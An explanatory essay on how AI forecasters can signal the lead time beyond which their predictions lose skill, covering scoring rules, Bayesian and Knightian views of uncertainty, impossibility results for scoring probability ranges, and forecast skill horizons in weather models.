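# How AI forecasters should signal a prediction horizon beyond which they cannot see

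## What it means for a forecaster to be unable to see further

A prediction horizon is the point beyond which a forecaster's predictions are no better than those anyone could make without special skill. Its distance depends on the subject. Weather forecasters lose their advantage over seasonal averages within weeks, while astronomers can date an eclipse centuries ahead. If a forecaster keeps producing numbers past its horizon with the same apparent precision, readers cannot tell where its knowledge ended. A forecaster signals its horizon by marking that point in the forecast itself.

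Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made an old problem bigger. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, although the human data dates from 2024. Most of the evidence comes from questions resolved within months, but people already ask the same systems about much later dates. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked two commercial AI forecasters whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. FutureSearch's system gave 7% and Preseen's gave 8.8%. Nobody can check the 7% for fourteen years, yet it looks the same as a 7% forecast about next week. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026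 AI forecasts and rationales* sets AI forecasts about American politics beside those of experts and lets readers filter them by horizon.

### One question at two distances

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Institute's public test of AI forecasters. A sample question in the paper is whether US core consumer-price inflation, which leaves out food and energy, will be above 3% next month. For each question drawn from a data series, the test asks for eight forecasts that differ only in lead time, the time between making a forecast and the date its outcome becomes known. The lead times range from seven days to ten years.

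Forecasters predicting inflation one month ahead have a lot to go on, because they can watch fuel prices directly and rents move slowly. Before the report for October 2026, analysts expected consumer prices to have risen 0.3% over the month. *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026) gives the actual figure as 0.4%. One month proves little about the analysts, but the error of 0.1 percentage points is an example of how small a near miss can be.

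The Philadelphia Fed's quarterly poll of professional forecasters includes a ten-year inflation forecast. In the *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), they expected inflation of 2.6% in 2026 and an average of 2.30% a year over 2026 to 2035. US and Israeli strikes on Iran then sent energy prices up, as Mortgage Professional America's *Inflation forecast nearly doubles to 6%, raising pressure on mortgage rates* recounts. In the *Second Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the forecast for 2026 jumped to 3.5% and the ten-year average rose to 2.40%. In the *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the forecast for 2026 was 3.6% and the ten-year average was 2.30%.

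Since 2026 is itself one of the ten years, a rise of 0.9 points in that year alone lifts the average by 0.09. So the second-quarter shock left the forecasters' view of the other nine years almost where it was. (The survey figures are medians, which makes this arithmetic rough.)

The forecast may be this steady for either of two reasons, and the number alone doesn't show which. The forecasters may know something durable about the 2030s, namely that the Federal Reserve aims for 2% inflation and will usually get close. Or 2.30% may be what anyone would write down knowing only the target, and it doesn't change because the forecasters can't connect any news to it.

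### Calibration, sharpness and the scores

A single outcome can rarely show a probability to be wrong, so people judge forecasters over many questions. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that seven in ten of the events they give a 70% chance happen. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a simulation to show that good calibration does not imply knowledge.

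In each of 10,000 simulated rounds, a computer drew a number μ from a bell curve centred on zero with variance 1, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on μ, also with variance 1. Here μ represents everything anyone could know about the present state of the atmosphere. The ideal forecaster saw μ and issued the correct curve. The "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes, a wider curve centred on zero with variance 2. Both were well calibrated, as the ideal forecaster's 90% intervals contained the outcome in 90.0% of rounds and the climatological forecaster's in 90.7%. But the ideal forecaster was sharper, meaning that its forecasts were more concentrated. Its 90% intervals were 3.29 units wide, compared with 4.65 for the climatological forecaster.

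Lead time matters here if the correlation between today's μ and the target date's μ falls as the target date gets further away. When that correlation has dropped to 0.5, the best interval a forecaster can honestly give is about 4.35 wide. At a correlation of zero, the width is 4.65 and the ideal forecaster gives the same forecast as the climatological one. The ideal forecaster remains perfectly calibrated throughout, even well past its horizon.

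Scores combine calibration and sharpness into one number. For a yes-or-no question, the usual choice is the Brier score, (f − o)², where f is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. If it believes an event has a 70% chance, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Overstating its confidence by reporting 90%, or understating it by reporting 50%, gives a worse expected score of 0.25.

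For numerical outcomes the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does the same job. It adds up the Brier scores of every possible threshold (will the figure be at or below 0.1%, at or below 0.2%, and so on):

CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

Here F(y) is the probability the forecaster gives to an outcome of y or less, x is the actual outcome, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. If the forecast is a single number with no spread, the CRPS is the absolute error, so the analysts' 0.3% for October 2026 scores 0.1 percentage points. In the simulation, the ideal forecaster averaged a CRPS of 0.56 and the climatological forecaster averaged 0.78.

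A score means little without something to compare it with. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists that maintains a guide to checking forecasts, defines skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast. The reference is generally an unskilled forecast: random chance, persistence (the latest value continues) or climatology (the long-run record). When a perfect score is zero, as it is for Brier and CRPS, skill is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the reference's. The ideal forecaster's skill over climatology is 1 − 0.56/0.78, or about 0.28. The climatological forecaster is well calibrated, but its skill is zero by definition.

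The choice of reference matters more than it may seem. For US inflation over the coming year, persistence would give 3.7%, the 12-month rate for September 2026 in EconoTimes' *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month* (2026). The record of the last five years would give about 4.1% a year, going by the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). A longer record would give something else again. A forecaster might beat one of these and lose to another, so a claim about its skill horizon, the lead time at which its skill can no longer be told from zero, has to name the reference. (Finding that lead time from a limited record is a statistical problem of its own.)

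### What "I cannot see that far" can mean

When a forecaster says it cannot see past a certain date, it often means that its own skill runs out there. A track record can support that claim, and the sensible response is to ask a better forecaster. General ability is a poor guide to which forecaster is better. In the simulated world of *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable language models tended to make worse forecasts at the longest lead time.

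A much stronger claim is that nobody has skill beyond the date. Meteorologists can argue this for the weather, because small errors in measuring the present atmosphere grow until they make the forecast useless. The case is weaker for human affairs. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, hold that geopolitical events such as elections have a high "irreducible error" and that trained humans are already close to it, so AI will not do meaningfully better. Alexander generally disagrees with them but has found no decisive refutation, and expects the next two years of results to settle the question. A track record alone can't establish that nobody can see further, because a better forecaster could still appear even if every one so far has failed. Establishing it also requires an argument about the process being forecast, so an AI system that has found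 only its own limit has no grounds for claiming that the limit applies to all forecasters.

The sentence can also mean that the list of possible outcomes is incomplete. Someone in 2024 might have asked whether US 12-month inflation for October 2026 would be above 3%, with yes and no as the only answers. The 2025 government shutdown interrupted the collection of price data, which left no October 2025 figure to compare with, and the October 2026 report contained no 12-month rate, as Cameron noted. A forecaster who had said 60% yes and 40% no would have assigned all the probability to two outcomes, neither of which occurred. Forecasting platforms annul such questions, and Bright Line Watch keeps annulled questions on display for completeness. Adding "something else" to the list helps a little, but its probability is hard to estimate because few records exist of how often unlisted outcomes happen.

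Being unable to see further differs from facing ordinary chance. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss, and a 50% forecast always gets a Brier score of 0.25. But the forecaster knows both outcomes and the process behind them, so further research would not change the forecast. The 50% is as good for a toss in ten years as for the next one. By contrast, someone who gives 50% on a question about inflation in 2036 without having thought about it might move to 30% after an hour's reading. Karger and colleagues describe 0.25 as the score of an uninformed 50%, and their original rules also counted a missing forecast on a data-series question as 50%. Because the coin forecaster, the person who has not thought about the question and the system that returns no forecast all get 0.25, the difference has to show in what the forecaster reports.

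Unlike the coin, many long-range questions may have no stable process behind them, which is worse than a forecaster running out of skill. A forecaster without skill can normally fall back on a base rate, the frequency of such events in the past, but Gneiting and colleagues point out that climatological forecasting presupposes a stable climate. Structural unpredictability means that the process generating outcomes may change in ways the forecaster's evidence does not describe, so that even the base rate is no longer a sound guide. A lasting change of this kind is called a regime change. The forecasters' 2.30% for the coming decade depends on the central bank keeping its 2% target. If the United States dropped the target, decades of inflation data gathered under it would be of little use for predicting what came next.

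Track records can become less reliable in the same way. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people earned good reputations for forecasting AI when the outcome depended mainly on technical progress, and that their methods work less well now that politics and economics matter more. The problem is still open for AI forecasters. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) list calibration under such shifts as future work in their survey of the field, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*.

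### Five possible signals

Suppose an AI forecaster has to say whether US inflation will be above 3% in 2036, but its forecasts stop being skillful well before then. It has at least five options. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

1. It can give a spread-out probability and leave it at that: 35%, or for the rate itself a wide curve with most of its weight between 0% and 7%. Economists already do this at shorter range. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2025) they divided their probability among ten possible ranges for a related inflation measure in 2025 and 2026.

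2. It can give a base rate labelled as one: "35%, the share of past years above 3%, with no adjustment." The figure may be identical to the one above. The label adds that the forecaster's own research contributed nothing to it.

3. It can attach a second-order range, which expresses uncertainty about which probability is right: "35%, but anything from 15% to 55% would be defensible." For a fair coin the range would shrink to a point. The nearest familiar thing is the band that the Philadelphia Fed draws around its ten-year inflation forecast, which covers the middle half of the forecasters' answers. That band measures disagreement between people, though, and people can agree closely while all knowing very little.

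4. It can make the forecast conditional and warn what would break it: "25% if the Federal Reserve keeps its target; disregard this if it doesn't." FutureSearch's answer on the common cold contained half of such a warning. The explanation called the goal an extraordinarily high bar "without transformative AI acceleration", and a reader cannot tell whether the 7% covers futures in which that acceleration happens. Conditional forecasts also take skill of their own. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

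5. It can abstain, either from the whole question or from part of its time range, for instance by forecasting each year to 2028 and stopping there. Somebody who has to sign a ten-year contract will still need a number, and will now get it from somewhere else.

These options don't match the meanings of "cannot see" one to one. A labelled base rate suits a forecaster that has no skill left while the old process continues. If the process may change, the label is still accurate, but the number may mislead. A second-order range can cover doubt about the probability of a listed outcome, but it can't cover an outcome that nobody listed. A warning about what would break the forecast can name a way for the process to change, provided the forecaster has thought of it.

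## Whether a spread-out probability already says everything

A Bayesian treats probability as a degree of belief that changes with the evidence. On this view, an AI forecaster with no special knowledge of inflation in 2036 can express its ignorance by keeping its probability close to the historical frequency or, for a numerical forecast, by giving a wide distribution. A separate warning about its horizon would add little. The opposing view is named after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't. A Knightian thinks that for some questions any single probability misrepresents what the forecaster knows.

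### The case for always giving a number

Bayesians start from the fact that people have to act. Suppose a pension fund can pay $30 for a contract that pays $100 if US inflation is above 3% in 2036. Leaving aside interest and any dislike of risk, the fund should buy if the probability is above 30% and refuse if it is below. If its advisers decline to name a probability, the fund still has to buy or refuse, and either choice implies a judgment about the odds that nobody can examine because the advisers never stated it.

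Vague words also lose information. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. In their written advice to President Kennedy, they called this "a fair chance", which he took to mean favourable odds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, opens with this story and then measures how much accuracy forecasts lose through such vagueness.

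Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers, 1,832 people, made 888,328 percentage forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a coarser category and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, for example, forecasts below 50% became 25% and those above 50% became 75%.

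The categories mimic the language of intelligence reports. The two-category scheme stands for phrases like "we assess", from which a reader learns little more than that the writer thinks a statement is likely true. The three-category scheme stands for low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-category scheme for a verbal scale from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the average rise in Brier score, where a higher score means a worse forecast.

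| Scale after rounding | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, official 2015 widths | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three categories | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two categories | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' average percentage losses from rounding are large partly because their original scores were so good. A forecast of 2% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0004, and rounding it to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. Their median losses were smaller, at 142% with two categories and 10% with seven equal ones. Still, rounding made their scores worse in every part of the scale, including around 50%. For everyone else, rounding forecasts below about 15% or above about 85% made the average score worse but the median score slightly better, which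 suggests that some people were overconfident when they gave extreme forecasts.

Friedman and colleagues also checked whether easy short-range questions explained the result. They excluded 109,240 near-certain forecasts made in the last two weeks before a question closed and split the rest into three equal groups by lead time. The losses from rounding were generally consistent across the groups. But the average forecast came only 76 days before its question closed, and they acknowledge that the data can't describe forecasts several years ahead.

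So the study offers only indirect support for giving a number about 2036, though part of its logic carries over. If a forecaster with no skill at ten years uses a base rate of 35%, and that rate still holds, the expected Brier score is 0.2275. Rounding the 35% to 25% worsens the score to 0.2375. A sound base rate is therefore worth stating exactly, even by a forecaster who has nothing to add to it. The calculation fails if the process behind the base rate has changed.

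In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, Lewis (2020) proposes giving an exact figure and adding how far it is likely to move. For example, someone whose best guess is 0.37 might add that another hour's thought would probably shift it up or down by a factor of two. This responds to the common worry that an exact figure makes a guess look like a measurement. Rounding to "roughly 0.4" would make the guess less precise without telling anyone how much it might change.

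### The case against a single number

John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for some matters, such as the interest rate twenty years ahead, there was no scientific basis for any calculable probability: "We simply do not know." The philosopher John Stuart Mill had been stricter, holding that probability estimates had no real value unless they came from large amounts of reliable data. The tournament results count heavily against Mill, because the volunteers' exact percentages were informative even though few of their questions came with such data, but they don't bear on Keynes's claim about interest rates twenty years ahead.

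In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that no single probability can explain. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black. When the choice is between "black or yellow" and "red or yellow", many of the same people pick "black or yellow". The first choice suggests that they think black is less likely than red, but the second suggests the opposite, because yellow appears in both options. They seem to prefer whichever bet has known odds.

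A Bayesian can call this a mistake. Supporters of imprecise probabilities would instead change the model of belief, representing it with a set of probabilities rather than one. In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of red is one third, but the probability of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. Somebody who judges each bet by its worst case can consistently make both of Ellsberg's choices, preferring red to black, and "black or yellow" (whose probability is exactly two thirds) to "red or yellow" (whose probability could be as low as one third).

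*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) applies the idea to weather, where a forecaster with limited data might put the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, quote the philosopher Jim Joyce, who treats the width of such a range as a rough measure of how specific the evidence is. Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, explains Joyce's position with a "mystery coin". A person knows only that the coin's chance of landing heads is between 5% and 95%. Joyce thinks that someone who answers 50% acts as though they had a reason to rule out all the other values.

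Using a range of probabilities can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a shop sells two tickets for 40 cents each. One pays $1 if the mystery coin lands heads, and the other pays $1 if it lands tails. A person who judges each offer alone by its worst case refuses both, because each might have only a 5% chance of paying. Yet the two tickets together cost 80 cents and are certain to pay $1. Anyone with a single probability for heads would buy at least one of them.

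Carr (2019) adds that probability ranges have the same arbitrariness their supporters hoped to avoid. A forecaster who can't justify 60% for rain may find it just as hard to justify 50% and 70% as the ends of a range. Carr would describe the forecaster as uncertain about what to believe, a description that doesn't require imprecise probabilities.

The Knightian argument that seems hardest to answer concerns outcomes that nobody has listed. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gives an example in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), in which someone 200 years ago asks whether physics will be the fastest-moving science in 2023. They could spread their probability across every science they know and every future science they can imagine, and would still very likely miss computer science. They might add some probability for "a science I can't conceive of", but they would have to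 get that figure by reflecting on their own ignorance, because nothing in their picture of the sciences could supply it.

### Two forecasters who both say 50%

Coins give the simplest example of how much a single probability leaves out. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler compare someone who judges a strange coin fair after tossing it scores of times with someone who believes it is fair without having seen it. A Bayesian can describe both people's beliefs with Beta distributions, a standard way to represent belief about a coin's bias (its long-run share of heads). Under a Beta(a, b) belief, the probability of heads on the next toss is a/(a + b). Each head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b.

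Suppose a veteran holds a Beta(500, 500) belief about a coin's bias, roughly what 1,000 evenly split tosses would produce. A newcomer holds Beta(1, 1), under which every bias from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Both give a 50% chance of heads. After the coin lands heads once, the veteran's estimate rises to 501/1001, or 50.05%, and the newcomer's rises to 2/3, or 66.7%.

The difference between them doesn't matter for a single bet on the first toss. Each thinks a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth 50 cents, and expects a Brier score of 0.25.

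The difference between the newcomer and the veteran matters once they can watch a toss before betting. Suppose tickets on heads and on tails each cost 50 cents and pay $1 if they win. After seeing one toss, the newcomer will back whichever side came up and expect a profit of 16.7 cents, so the newcomer should pay up to that much to see it. Seeing the toss is worth only 0.05 cents to the veteran. They also disagree about longer runs. The newcomer gives a 9.1% chance of ten heads in a row, and the veteran gives 0.1%.

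A Bayesian can fairly point out that all of this follows from ordinary probability. The veteran and the newcomer hold different distributions over the coin's bias, and nothing about the example requires a new kind of uncertainty. But somebody who receives only the figure "50%" can't recover the distribution behind it. A company deciding whether to build a plant now or wait a year for more information needs to know which kind of 50% it has. Here Lewis's suggestion works well: the newcomer can say "50%, but one toss would move me to 67% or 33%". (Some researchers now train language models to output a distribution over probabilities, which would hold the same information.)

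A Knightian can also reply that the newcomer had no grounds for choosing Beta(1, 1). Beta(2, 2) and Beta(0.5, 0.5) also give 50% at the start, but after one head they give 60% and 75%. The choice of distribution matters most when there is little data, which is also when there is least reason to prefer any of them. The newcomer could use all three and honestly report a range of 60% to 75%.

But a forecaster whose set contained every possible Beta distribution would never learn anything. The set would include Beta(1, 1,000,000), which still gives only a 0.1% chance of heads after 1,000 heads in a row, and others that would take even more heads to shift. A forecaster who wants to learn has to exclude some possibilities without evidence against them.

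Both forecasters also assume that nobody changes the coin. Suppose the veteran thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has swapped it for an unfamiliar one, for which the veteran's prior would be Beta(1, 1). The veteran's probability of heads is still 50%, but after one head it rises to 51.7% instead of 50.05%. Watching a toss is now worth 1.7 cents, about 34 times as much as before. A possible regime change can therefore make new information far more valuable without changing the headline probability. The veteran can easily account for this with the Bayesian method after thinking of the swap.

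### Why a single score can't reward honest ranges

Forecasters who report ranges of probabilities need an incentive to report them honestly. The Brier score provides one for single probabilities. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011) asked whether some version of the score could provide one for ranges.

Suppose a forecaster reports that an event's probability lies between p and q. A generous scoring rule would use whichever end of the range is nearer to the outcome, so the penalty would be (1 − q)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. A range from 0% to 100% would then always get a perfect score of zero, making it the safest report.

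Adding a penalty for width to the score doesn't solve the problem, because the size of the penalty determines the best width and what the forecaster knows has no effect on it. If the penalty is the full width, q − p, the range from 25% to 75% scores 9/16 whatever happens and a plain 50% scores 1/4, so a forecaster has no reason to report the range. If the penalty is one fifth of the width, the range from 20% to 80% beats every other range centred on 50%, however the event turns out.

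Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that every continuous score of this kind fails. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalised the proof and presented the result as a clash between six assumptions:

1. A belief can be a set of probabilities, such as a range (imprecision).
2. Its inaccuracy is a single number (quantifiability).
3. That number depends only on the belief and on whether the event happens (extensionality).
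4. Similar ranges get similar scores (continuity).
5. If a forecaster considers one belief rational, it must also accept any belief that scores at least as well whatever happens (admissibility).
6. A rational forecaster considers its own belief the only rational one (strict immodesty). This is what makes an honest report the uniquely best one.

The proof is short. Suppose two different ranges get the same score when the event happens. One of them must score at least as well as the other when the event doesn't happen, so it does at least as well in both cases. A forecaster who holds the other range would have to accept it as rational too, which strict immodesty forbids. So every range needs a score of its own for the case where the event happens. But a range has two ends that can move separately, which means that the possible ranges fill a two-dimensional area, while scores lie along a line.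 No continuous rule can give every point of an area a different place on a line. (Removing three points from an area leaves it in one piece, whereas removing three points from a stretch of line breaks it.)

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that allowing infinite scores doesn't get around this, and that a score with jumps would need them in every neighbourhood of ranges, however small. They instead drop strict immodesty, so that forecasters must consider their own range rational but may consider other ranges rational too. Under some further mild conditions, every range then gets exactly the score of some single probability inside it. If that probability is the midpoint, "anywhere from 0% to 100%" scores the same as "50%", so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting how little it knows.

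Schoenfield reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. As a single probability of heads increases from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads rises continuously from worst to best, so for any given range, some single probability is equally accurate if the coin lands heads. The two must also be equally accurate if it lands tails. Otherwise one would be more accurate for tails and no less accurate for heads, which her assumptions rule out. Every range about the coin is therefore matched in accuracy by some single probability however the coin lands, so if accuracy is all that matters, nobody can be required to hold a range.

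These results concern only ranges of probability for events. They don't apply to a 90% interval for next year's inflation, which a proper score can handle. They also don't apply to the veteran and the newcomer, whose Beta distributions are precise and will earn different scores over a series of tosses.

Seidenfeld and colleagues found a way to reward honesty even when forecasters give a range of probabilities, provided they judge by the worst case. It uses one score for the lower end of the range and another for the upper. The two scores can't be added together, so a tournament would have to rank forecasters on one and use the other only to break ties.

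Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary proper score but ask the forecaster to list every forecast that would be best according to at least one of the probabilities in its set. The list reproduces the set. If the forecaster has to name a single number instead, its answer depends on how it makes decisions. One that judges by the worst case will answer 50% under the Brier score whenever its range includes 50%. With a range of 30% to 90% it says 50%, and with a range of 60% to 90% it says 60%. A 50% from such a forecaster may reflect caution more than the likelihood of the event. *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* likewise finds that only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule favour imprecise beliefs.

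Despite this, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler don't give up ranges, because they think imprecision reflects the quality of the evidence, which is different from accuracy. A well-informed person and a lucky guesser can hold the same belief and be equally accurate. That seems right, and it suggests that an AI forecaster should report the strength of its evidence separately, and that evaluators will need to test that report by something other than the forecast's accuracy.

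### When the two sides talk to each other

Ngo's concern is mostly practical. He thinks many arguments about the risk of catastrophe from AI go wrong because people follow different norms when they state probabilities. Under what he calls inside-view norms, people report what their model of the world implies, without adjusting for flaws in it that they can't identify. Under Knightian norms, they adjust for such flaws first, so someone who can't imagine a plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate might still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because their imagination is a poor guide to such things.

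When a speaker who follows inside-view norms puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 90%, a Knightian listener assumes that the figure already allows for unknown flaws, and hears a claim to foresight that nobody could have. The two then argue about whether anyone can be so sure and never discuss the speaker's reasons. Ngo advises speakers to describe their models ("I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive") and, if they give a number, to mention that it leaves out the usual Knightian allowance. The same confusion can easily arise with an AI forecaster, because a user who reads "7%" doesn't know which norm the forecaster followed.

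*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* suggests making the allowance explicit with the form "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". Ngo would estimate Z from the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how many successful predictions it has made. The format is useful, but Z can mean two different things. If Z is the chance that the question is badly posed, it is a third outcome, which forecasters can score like any other. If Z is probability that the forecaster can't assign to either side, then "35% true, 45% false, 20% unknown" amounts to a range of 35% to 55% for the probability that the claim is true, and the impossibility results apply to that range.

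In the post's comments, one person proposed naming the conditions under which a model would break down, because if parts of a model are falsifiable, people can tell when reality has departed from it. Another objected that in very unfamiliar situations people may not foresee even the general type of failure. Ngo agreed that this describes the central cases, where a forecaster's basic concepts may turn out not to apply. Both points seem correct, and a list of breaking conditions is worth having even if it is incomplete.

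Other commenters questioned whether the allowance should change anything. One argued that unknown unknowns apply equally to every hypothesis, so they can weaken confidence but can't change which hypothesis looks best. That seems too strong, since a long chain of assumptions has more places to fail than a short one. Another commenter noted that doubt about a model is reassuring only if the fallback is too. In the inflation case, a forecaster that distrusts its model of 2036 has to fall back on some base rate, and its forecast then depends mostly on which one it chooses.

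The sharpest criticism was that people often declare uncertainty Knightian without saying why. A commenter contrasted this with pinball, where someone can show from the physics that nobody can predict the ball's path beyond a certain number of bounces. The commenter also pointed out that Knight allowed for estimates under uncertainty, and that forecasting platforms produce them all the time.

### What each side must concede

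The Bayesian has to accept that a probability for one event only summarizes a belief. That summary is enough for someone who must make a single bet now. But most people who ask about 2036 will have chances to wait, investigate or change course, so the forecaster should also say how far new evidence would move the probability. Evaluators can check this second forecast against later updates. The Bayesian also has to accept that a wide distribution covers only the outcomes and processes its author has thought of.

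The Knightian has to accept that uncertainty doesn't excuse anyone from choosing, and that it doesn't by itself favor either choice. Being unable to calculate the odds of high inflation in 2036 is no more a reason to refuse the $30 contract than to buy it. A Knightian who objects to numbers also has to explain why they are unsuitable for the particular question and lead time, because forecasters have already shown useful precision on political questions that many experts thought too complex for it. The ends of a range need reasons too, and a forecaster can widen the range just to avoid being wrong, so giving a range is not automatically more honest than giving a number.

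## How to measure where skill ends

A forecaster has to find out where its skill ends before it can signal that point to users. Meteorologists have the most developed method for this, because they make the same kinds of forecast every day, learn the outcomes within weeks and have decades of records for comparison. In *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, Buizza and Leutbecher (2015) compared forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with climatology, the distribution of past weather for the time of year. They defined the horizon as the lead time at which a forecast stops beating climatology.

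### The procedure, step by step

For each forecast, ECMWF ran its weather model 51 times from slightly different starting conditions. The results form an ensemble, and their spread gives a probability for each outcome. Buizza and Leutbecher took 107 such forecasts from July 2012 to July 2013, each reaching 32 days ahead, and analyzed them in four steps.

1. They removed the model's known bias. ECMWF had rerun the model for the same weeks of the previous 20 years, which gave 500 simulations to compare with the actual weather. They subtracted the average error for each place and lead time.

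2. They built a reference forecast, an ensemble of 100 stretches of real weather from the same weeks in earlier years.

3. They calculated the CRPS of both ensembles at every point on a grid, then averaged it over a region and over all 107 dates.

4. They tested the difference at each lead time. An average over 107 dates can favour the model by luck, so they estimated how much it would vary from sample to sample, using Student's t-distribution and allowing for the fact that forecasts a few days apart tend to share errors. The horizon is the lead time at which at least 1% of this estimated distribution favours climatology.

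For conditions at one place and one moment, the horizon came out at 16 to 23 days, depending on the variable and the region. It was longer for averages. Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe (2015), in *Living with the butterfly effect*, give these horizons, in days, for temperature roughly 1.5 kilometres above sea level:

| Region | 40-minute average | 2-day average | 8-day average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern hemisphere | 23 | 25 | more than 28 |
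| Southern hemisphere | 16.5 | 18 | 25 |
| Tropics | 22 | 26 | more than 28 |

Averaging cancels out the day-to-day fluctuations that nobody can predict and leaves the slower patterns. A forecaster who has no idea how warm a particular Tuesday will be in four weeks may still know that the week is likely to be warm overall. For monthly sea temperatures in the tropical Pacific, the horizon can reach a year. So the weather has no single horizon, and presumably neither does the economy or politics. An AI forecaster that can't usefully predict inflation for a particular month of 2029 might still have some skill in predicting the average for the year.

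Buizza and colleagues admit that skill near the horizon is very small and that few people may be able to use it.

### Lorenz's limit and the AI weather models

In the 1960s, meteorologists put the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks. Edward Lorenz made the best-known argument for a limit in 1969. Errors in measuring the atmosphere grow faster when they cover a smaller area, and then spread to larger scales. Each improvement in measurement therefore adds less time to the forecast than the one before, and under some conditions the forecast fails after a finite time no matter how small the initial error is. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. For one version of his simplified equations, Lorenz calculated a limit of 16.8 days.

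Buizza and Leutbecher found that single forecasts of pressure patterns in the northern hemisphere had skill for 17 days, and the full ensemble for 22. In the southern hemisphere, the single forecast lasted longer, at 21.5 days compared with 19 for the ensemble. They scored the single forecasts by root-mean-square error and the ensembles by CRPS, so a horizon can evidently shift by several days with the type of forecast and the score.

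AI weather models, which learn from past weather instead of solving physical equations, have reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) examines this question using Google DeepMind's model GraphCast. For dates throughout 2020, the researchers adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjustments were about as small as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 cases, the researchers fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather and could detect skill up to day 33.

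Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and present the result as proof that such starting conditions exist. But 33 days is only one day more than the period they fitted. The forecasts fitted to just 14 days are more informative. They kept an advantage over unadjusted forecasts until about day 30, roughly 16 days after the last weather used in the fitting, which is close to the old limit. Some of the adjustment also corrected GraphCast's own flaws. At four days it reduced GraphCast's error by 62%, but the same starting conditions reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 21%.

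Vonich and Hakim suggest that small errors may matter less to large weather patterns than Lorenz thought, since GraphCast forecasts well even though small errors don't grow rapidly in it. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) give a different explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They trained neural networks on an artificial atmosphere that had known equations, a butterfly effect, and both slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. Networks given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, didn't reproduce the butterfly effect but forecast those variables well. Networks given everything reproduced something like it, but their forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version that steps forward 24 hours at a time stayed skillful for 9.3 days, and the one-hour version for 2.0 days.

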